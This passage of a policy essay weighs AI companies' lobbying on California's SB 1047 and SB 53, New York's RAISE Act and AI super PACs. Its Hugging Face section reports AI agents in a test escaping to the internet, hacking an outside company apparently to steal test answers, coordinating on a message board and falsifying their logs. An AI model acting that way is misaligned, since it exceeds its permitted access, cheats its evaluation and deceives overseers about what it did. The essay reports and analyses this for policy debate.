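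The final bill was weaker in one respect than what Anthropic had requested. Anthropic wanted the state to keep its power to act against a company that failed to publish or follow a safety plan, or that lied about one, before any harm occurred. The final text limited the main civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat. A developer that never wrote a plan would probably have faced an injunction but no fine. Blaming Anthropic alone for that gap would be unfair.

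Several of Anthropic's requests also don't look like those of a company trying to hurt smaller rivals. It wanted the compute threshold to move only upwards, and it asked to exempt more fine-tuning than the final bill did. The request that looks most commercial was to delete the pricing rule, which would have stopped cloud companies from giving favoured developers a better deal. Anthropic bought much of its computing from Amazon and Google, both of which had invested in it. But start-ups had also complained about the rule, and it had little to do with catastrophes.

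Anthropic does fairly well on the tightening test. It had reserved the right to withhold support if it got only some of its amendments. When it got about half and the bill was close to passing, it moved towards supporting the bill instead of finding new objections. Anthropic wrote that the burden was feasible while competing developers were predicting serious harm to the industry, which was useful to Wiener. But its support was cautious. The letter listed benefits and drawbacks without asking the governor to sign, which let Anthropic earn some goodwill from both sides. The burden test adds little in Anthropic's favour, since it already had a safety policy and would have looked good when a court compared protocols.

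Anthropic later described the bill more harshly, referring to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" when it endorsed Wiener's next bill in 2025. That phrase reasonably describes the early drafts but does not fit the final bill well, since Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended version let each company decide the details of its safety protocol.

The best evidence for choosing between the two readings is what Anthropic did as the science matured. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic predicted that prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years. If it had only wanted to escape enforcement, we would expect it to have kept arguing that the science was too immature for such rules. Instead, in July 2026, Amodei asked for a federal agency that could block a model's release, which is much stricter than anything Anthropic had persuaded Wiener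 to remove. This favours the reading that Anthropic wanted to repair the bill, though asking for an agency commits a company to less than supporting a bill that is about to pass.

Anthropic's staff presumably discussed which amendments to demand, and internal documents could show whether they worried mainly about bad safety rules or about lawsuits. That evidence would not show whether the amendments were good policy. To judge the policy, one would need to find cases in which a developer broke its own safety plan without causing harm, and decide whether an injunction would have been enough to correct the lapse. If such lapses turn out to be common and courts are slow to respond, the amendments did serious damage, even if Anthropic proposed them in good faith.

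### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) objected to the bill for different reasons from most of the companies. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, regardless of whether anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting or given it sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

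The first objection is an argument for a broader law than SB 1047, the opposite of what investors and start-ups had asked for. The second is close to Google and Microsoft's argument in Brussels for regulating risky uses instead of general-purpose models. That principle is sensible for hiring software but less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that can help build one is dangerous even if most of its customers use it to write emails.

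Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The companies' lobbying may still have influenced him, since he opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But nothing in the message shows that he vetoed the bill for the reasons the companies gave.

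Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom then convened academics and other experts to recommend an approach to frontier models. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, the narrower bill that followed in 2025.

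## California's SB 53 and its sequels, 2025 to 2026

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which imposed much lighter duties than Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. It made California the first state with a law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report certain serious incidents to the state, but they do not need outside audits. The leading companies already published much of this information, so endorsing SB 53 committed them to far less than endorsing SB 1047 would have.

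### What the law requires

SB 53 covers developers that train, or start to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The details below come from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill from 11 September, shortly before it passed.

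A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't prescribe any of these choices. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Frontier developers with less revenue need only publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

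SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

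Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
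- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception

The law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. According to a California State Senate press release, the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

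### What legislators removed

The committee had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0. Legislators then narrowed the bill to answer its opponents' concerns. The most important changes were these:

| Earlier version | Version of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |
| "Large" developers start at $100 million in revenue | They start at $500 million |
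| Some incidents reportable without actual harm | Several kinds reportable only if they cause harm |
| Attorney general can change which developers the law covers | Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature |
| Developers publish risk assessments of internally used models | They send confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors have whistleblower protection | Only certain employees have it |
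| Ban on false or misleading statements about risk | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Cities and counties can regulate frontier models | State law preempts local rules |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving even the cheapest covered model could have cost $10 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who could safely speak up. An engineer who finds a danger outside their own job, or a contractor hired to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it, has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

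Some of the cuts are easier to defend. For example, a detailed public account of what an unreleased model can do might help someone decide whether to steal it. The committee did not record which company or association asked for each change, so nobody can trace these amendments to one company's requests, as they can with Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047.

### What the companies said in 2025

OpenAI did not take a formal position on SB 53. On 11 August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about state AI regulation without mentioning SB 53, although it was the state's main frontier safety bill. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant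 federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it intended to sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models. Lehane also wanted the state to exempt small developers, and warned against creating a version "for AI innovation" of California's environmental review law, which critics blame for blocking construction.

Lehane's proposal would have done more than avoid duplicate paperwork, which is a reasonable aim. It would have let a company meet California's requirements by signing another framework, even a less strict one. According to the California State Senate press release, companies give their safety plans to a government agency under the EU's rules, whereas SB 53 makes them public. The exemption could therefore have kept Californians from seeing the documents the bill was meant to reveal. It would also have covered the EU code's other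 full signatories, but Meta only if it made a federal agreement. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but only if the federal one is at least as strict.

OpenAI published the letter the next day with a warning about a "patchwork" of state rules, since about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures (OpenAI, 2025). Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the company's stated interest in harmonised rules "very disingenuous" because it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected it simply wanted to "make the number of bills go down" (Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*).

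Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. No other frontier developer appears in the committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents.

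Most of the organised opposition came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, jointly took an "oppose unless amended" position. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before being penalised. They also thought the law should cover small developers of dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. But removing the revenue limit would not have brought DeepSeek-V3 under the law, because it used about a thirtieth of the compute in SB 53's threshold, and the associations' letter did not propose lowering that threshold.

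After Newsom signed the law, a Meta spokesman called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Meta risked nothing by saying this, because the bill had already been signed. One of its trade associations had opposed the bill 18 days earlier. Lehane repeated OpenAI's preference for national rules, and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs said the law put start-ups at a disadvantage (DeepLearning.AI's *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*). But as with SB 1047, the compute threshold excludes nearly all start-ups, and those that cross it have only light duties if their revenue is below $500 million.

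### What Anthropic's endorsement shows

SB 53 placed very little burden on Anthropic under the burden test, because the company already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. A rent-seeker in the same position would have endorsed the bill for the goodwill alone.

Anthropic in effect replied that the bill would bind companies later, when keeping their promises might cost more. It warned in its letter that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's framework will one day require it to delay a release, at a cost of $200 million. A company with a voluntary framework could abandon it then, but one that could not escape its promise would face an expected cost of $20 million, even if the law added nothing to its spending today.

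This is a good argument for a stricter law than SB 53. A company in that position could lawfully rewrite its framework, release the model and publish its reasons within 30 days. If it broke the framework instead, it would owe at most $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for a single violation is $100,000, not $20 million. SB 53 mostly stops companies from backsliding in secret. That has some value, because employees, customers and legislators can object to a change they know about, and a company that lies about following its framework commits a separate violation.

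Anthropic's endorsement looks better given that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not endorse the bill. If their practices were similar to Anthropic's, the bill would have cost them little too, and endorsing it could have earned them the same goodwill. They may have worried that other states would pass conflicting laws, or that California would tighten this one later. They may also have expected an endorsement to annoy the Trump administration and the rest of the industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill despite facing the same risks.

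It also had more to gain, because it presents itself as the safety-focused developer, and the law would make less forthcoming rivals publish too. xAI, for instance, had released Grok 4 that July and did not publish a safety report at first. But the commercial advantage from making xAI write one is surely small.

The timing also counts partly in Anthropic's favour. It endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, when Newsom had already vetoed one frontier AI bill and might have vetoed another, so its support could have made a difference. But legislators had weakened the bill three days earlier, and Anthropic did not ask them in its letter to restore the audits or the larger penalty. Asking for those in the last week of the session might have endangered the bill. The endorsement is modest evidence that Anthropic wanted binding rules, but gives little indication of how much the company would have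 given up to get them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had got into outside organisations' systems.

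At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The main reason is probably that nobody was hurt. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under the law's final text, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Legislators had narrowed the definition of some incidents in this way in September 2025.

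The clause on deception fits better, because the agents falsified their logs and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But a developer could argue that the exception for tests applied, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

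Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, since that bill required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had demonstrably increased.

OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the public about the hack, although Hugging Face could have done so anyway. OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, even though OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family that took part in the attack (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).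 A mandatory audit with an independent budget would have avoided these problems, but SB 53 had lost its audit requirement.

It is also uncertain whether companies are meeting the duties that remain. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's expert group in 2025 and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has since joined OpenAI. The report's recommendation, however, would give both companies more to disclose.

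### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI's global affairs team said on LinkedIn that it supported SB 53 and wanted it strengthened. In the post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked for mandatory monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

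OpenAI's request could be a way of raising rivals' costs. The company had already begun this kind of monitoring, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal requirement would therefore add little to its own costs, but competitors would have to catch up. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could create a "moat", though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

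The threshold test weakens this objection. Unless legislators also lowered the thresholds, the new duties would apply only to companies training the largest models, and perhaps only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies are OpenAI's most serious competitors, but they can afford monitoring.

Preventing a harsher law is a more plausible selfish motive. California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the hack, members of Congress were demanding records, and critics were saying that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. A narrow amendment about monitoring would burden OpenAI much less than mandatory audits or new liability. Lehane (2026) later explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had advocated prompt written notice to "affected parties" when a model breaks into their systems. This would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging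 Face about the hack, but not necessarily to tell the state, which was the gap in SB 53 the incident had exposed.

The request also came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. The delay may be innocent, because OpenAI had learned of the full problem only that summer, but it made the change very unlikely to become law before 2027.

### Four endorsements in September

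OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane announced its support for four California bills. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day.

| Bill | What it does | Who bears most of the cost | OpenAI's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI | Organisations seeking the status | 9 September, the day Newsom signed it |
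| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence | AI auditors | 9 September, the day Newsom signed it |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | 28 August, in a letter to the governor |
| AB 1864 | Requires sellers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making equipment to follow federal screening standards | Those sellers | 9 September, with the bill on its way to Newsom |

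OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 is very weak evidence of principle. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August (LegiScan, *CA SB813*), and by the end of 9 September no endorsement could affect either bill. OpenAI also had plenty of time to speak up earlier, since AB 1405 was already before a Senate committee in July 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

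Even an early endorsement would not have committed OpenAI to much. The two laws regulate people who audit AI companies, and neither restores the audit requirement that legislators had removed from SB 53. AB 1405 does not bar unregistered auditors from covered work until 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, still opposed both bills, arguing that California should not set its own standards while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

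In its April 2025 version, SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from AI models that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This closely resembled the safe harbour that Ball had proposed. Neither Xinhua's report nor CIO Dive's mentions any immunity in the law Newsom signed. OpenAI did not announce its support while the bill offered immunity, which is weak evidence against the theory that it backed the bill for legal protection.

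AB 1864 may be a useful safeguard against biological weapons, but other companies would pay for it. SB 1119 is the most informative of the four bills because it would regulate OpenAI's own product and OpenAI backed it before Newsom had decided whether to sign it. In *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI told Newsom that the bill built on protections the company had long supported. That lowers the added cost of compliance, as with Anthropic and SB 53, although OpenAI would still have had to pay for independent audits.

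### A change of mind or a cheap one

Lehane's post also says OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". This was true by August 2026 but is misleading about 2025. While legislators were debating the bill, OpenAI was not among its registered supporters, and Lehane was asking Newsom for an exemption that would have excused the company from state requirements. Some news reports instead overstate OpenAI's opposition. Engadget says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, before the bill existed, probably confusing it with SB 1047.

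Lehane was more candid about the four new bills. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them in the past and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. This is believable because, that summer, OpenAI's own models had attacked another company, and its next model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classed as critical. Changing its position after these events is less worrying than learning nothing from them would have been.

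The strongest evidence of OpenAI's sincerity is that it paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and spent engineering time and computing power on monitoring. These measures cost money whether or not any bill passed. But OpenAI may also have needed them to avoid another embarrassing hack, so they are clearer evidence that it took the danger seriously than that it wanted to be regulated.

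A sincere change of mind and a wish to avoid harsher rules would both have led OpenAI to speak up that summer. Its conduct in the next legislative session, which begins in December 2026, should help distinguish the two motives. If OpenAI has changed its mind, it should help draft its proposed amendments to SB 53, lobby for them, and keep supporting them if legislators add mandatory reports to the state or bring back audits. Support for audits is a fair test because Lehane says in his post that OpenAI supports independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. In California, he called for federal audit requirements and supported state standards for auditors in the meantime.

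Anthropic should face the same test. Xinhua's report on the signing of SB 813 and AB 1405 gives OpenAI's position but not Anthropic's, though one news story can't show that Anthropic stayed silent. If Anthropic also waited until the bills had passed, its support should count for no more than OpenAI's. It has voluntarily given a team from METR "employee-like access" to evaluate its systems (Anthropic), but it can withdraw that access at any time, which is the weakness it warned about when it endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations without triggering the law, yet OpenAI was the first to ask California to fix the law. Amodei's July proposal for a federal agency was much stricter but less likely to pass soon.

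On 18 September, before the next legislative session, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers will have another chance to lobby over details as the agencies work, and a company can use such lobbying to weaken a rule without publicly opposing it.

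## New York's RAISE Act and the companies' election spending

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with California's wording. By then some of the companies and investors involved had turned to elections, on which they would spend far more than anyone is known to have spent lobbying on the bill.

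### The bill and the law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required them to publish a safety protocol, record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators removed audits and whistleblower protections before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Some later summaries wrongly blame Hochul for those cuts.

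A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the following year. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's whole text with SB 53's. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, then won back a few provisions. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

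| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's first proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

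The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to far fewer incidents. The June bill required a report if someone stole a model's weights, if a developer's controls failed badly, or if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, as long as the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies SB 53's definitions, so a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. San Francisco Public Press (2026) called the result documentation after a disaster instead of early warning. That slightly overstates the change, because a model that deceives its developer can still trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

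Without the amendments, the law would have taken effect in March 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it would have had a much harder time arguing that the law did not apply. New York instead adopted the wording that, according to California officials, did not require a report.

Hochul's revenue limit exempts companies that train large models but sell little. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exceed the limit, so the change helped some of their newer rivals. This counts against the theory that the largest developers rewrote the law to shut out competitors. It fits better with the theory that they wanted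 light duties that were the same in both states.

The amendments also dropped a clause on *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook", since DeepSeek had reportedly used the technique. But the clause might not have applied to DeepSeek anyway. It covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while the bill imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

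New York's law goes beyond California's in some ways. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and require further reports, and large developers must fund the office and disclose their main owners. The office could therefore choose to restore some of the early warning that the legislature gave up, though the companies might persuade it not to.

### Who lobbied for the changes

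The best-documented campaign came from the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. According to state disclosures that Transformer reviewed, the group signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a push for a veto. The Chamber of Progress and the CCIA also asked for a veto.

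Anthropic also criticised the bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The complaint about definitions was arguable, but the one about smaller companies was weak for the same reason as start-ups' complaints about SB 1047: the $100 million threshold exempted nearly all such companies.

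Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support after Hochul signed the bill. They welcomed its similarity to California's law. Their support came too late to help the bill pass, and followed amendments that removed most of the new burdens it would have placed on them. It is about as informative as OpenAI's support for the two California audit laws on the day Newsom signed them.

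It is harder to establish that lobbying caused the rewrite. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, an industry association that wanted it to resemble California's law, held fundraisers for Hochul that autumn, according to Dayen in The American Prospect. But Bores also co-hosted a fundraiser for her, which raised nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions, and Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

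Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked. She may have been responding to someone else, or may have wanted a text that another Democratic governor had already signed. New York does not publish the negotiations over chapter amendments, so outsiders cannot trace each cut to a request.

### The super PACs

A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in mid-2025, had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wants light national rules instead of different rules in each state. In early December 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act, the network released its first advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress in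 Manhattan.

Public First Action, on the other side, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. San Francisco Public Press, citing Politico, reports that Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, mostly to support technology-friendly candidates in California and to oppose AI bills it considered burdensome.

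Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million. Public First's side therefore spent more, about $13 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, with 35.0% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1% in an early count.

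The race was a poor test of how much AI money can influence an election. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, who also had the support of the retiring congressman. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, so voters did not reject AI regulation by choosing him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise warned against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry.

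The November elections went badly for Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate they had backed most heavily. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every race their candidates were certain to win anyway, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. A high overall win rate is therefore weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future had also spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, despite reporting $34 million in cash.

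Public First predictably called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress in a year when many voters were angry about data centres (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so these candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

### Whose position a donation represents

Brockman's donations are the hardest part of this record to interpret under the consistency test. OpenAI's natural defence is that he gave as a private citizen and that the company's position was different. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that having similar laws in New York and California was "a big step in the right direction", while Leading the Future was attacking the bill's author.

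Critics do not distinguish between OpenAI and its investors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the super PACs as "backed by OpenAI" and says they aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2026), was more careful and described Leading the Future as underwritten by investors in OpenAI.

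The careful description is more accurate, but it does not clear OpenAI. An engineer's donation would tell us almost nothing about the company's policy, but Brockman is its president and helps decide what it does. His donation is fair evidence that at least one of the people running OpenAI wanted Leading the Future to succeed, though his colleagues may have disagreed. A public statement from OpenAI opposing the campaign against Bores would have been a good reason to discount that evidence.

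The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. Leading the Future attacked the original RAISE Act as part of a "patchwork" of state laws, and Lehane praised the final version for reducing the patchwork. Someone who wanted a single light standard could consistently have done both. That goal does not explain why Leading the Future kept spending against Bores until June 2026, three months after New York adopted California's standard. Defeating him could not change the law, but it could discourage other legislators from writing stricter ones, as Bores warned it would.

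If Brockman's personal money is only partial evidence about OpenAI, the same is true of Amodei's $1 million and Anthropic. Anthropic's $20 million and Meta's $65 million are different because the companies themselves gave the money.

The CCIA's request for a veto is weaker evidence about members such as Google and Meta, since other members may have outvoted them. But Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, so they probably cared what their association did. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, paid for advertisements against the bill. Those advertisements are much weaker evidence about the universities in the group, which may have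 joined for its work on datasets and never looked at its lobbying.

### What the money proves

A large donation shows that the donor cares about the outcome, which a press release may not. In the model of an endorsement, giving a sum *D* makes sense only if *q(B − C + wS) + R* is greater than *D*. If Anthropic's $20 million raised the chance of a federal safety law by two percentage points, then, ignoring any goodwill the donation earned, the law would have to be worth more than $1 billion to Anthropic. The calculation doesn't distinguish commercial gain from the value Anthropic puts on public safety, and either could believably be that large for a company of its size.

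On the self-interested reading, Anthropic was paying to promote rules that it already followed and some rivals did not, as with SB 53. An election fought partly over AI safety is also good advertising for a company that markets itself on safety. Allies in Congress are also useful to a company that has had serious disputes with the Trump administration.

On the principled reading, Anthropic spent money on a cause that could lead to stricter regulation of Anthropic itself. A Congress that took AI risk seriously might go well beyond disclosure and require audits, impose liability or limit releases. The donation also set Anthropic against a better-funded network and an administration that opposed state AI laws. Public First's side spent heavily to support Bores, whose bill Clark had criticised as too broad. A company that wanted only the rules it already met would have had little reason to want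 him in Congress.

The Bores race is the best evidence that Anthropic's support for regulation is principled, but that evidence is limited because Anthropic gave to a group, which chose the candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Such a victory would have been useful to Anthropic whatever its motive.

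The motives of Leading the Future's donors should be read in the same two ways. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that strict rules could hurt, but its partners may also sincerely believe that state laws would slow American AI and help China. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with the super PAC, said in *Debatable* that keeping AI's builders "at arm's length" would produce ignorant rules (Chalfant, 2026). That is a good argument for consulting the companies but a poor defence of the campaign against Bores, who had sent the leading developers drafts of his bill and received detailed comments from some of them.

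### What federal lobbying reports leave out

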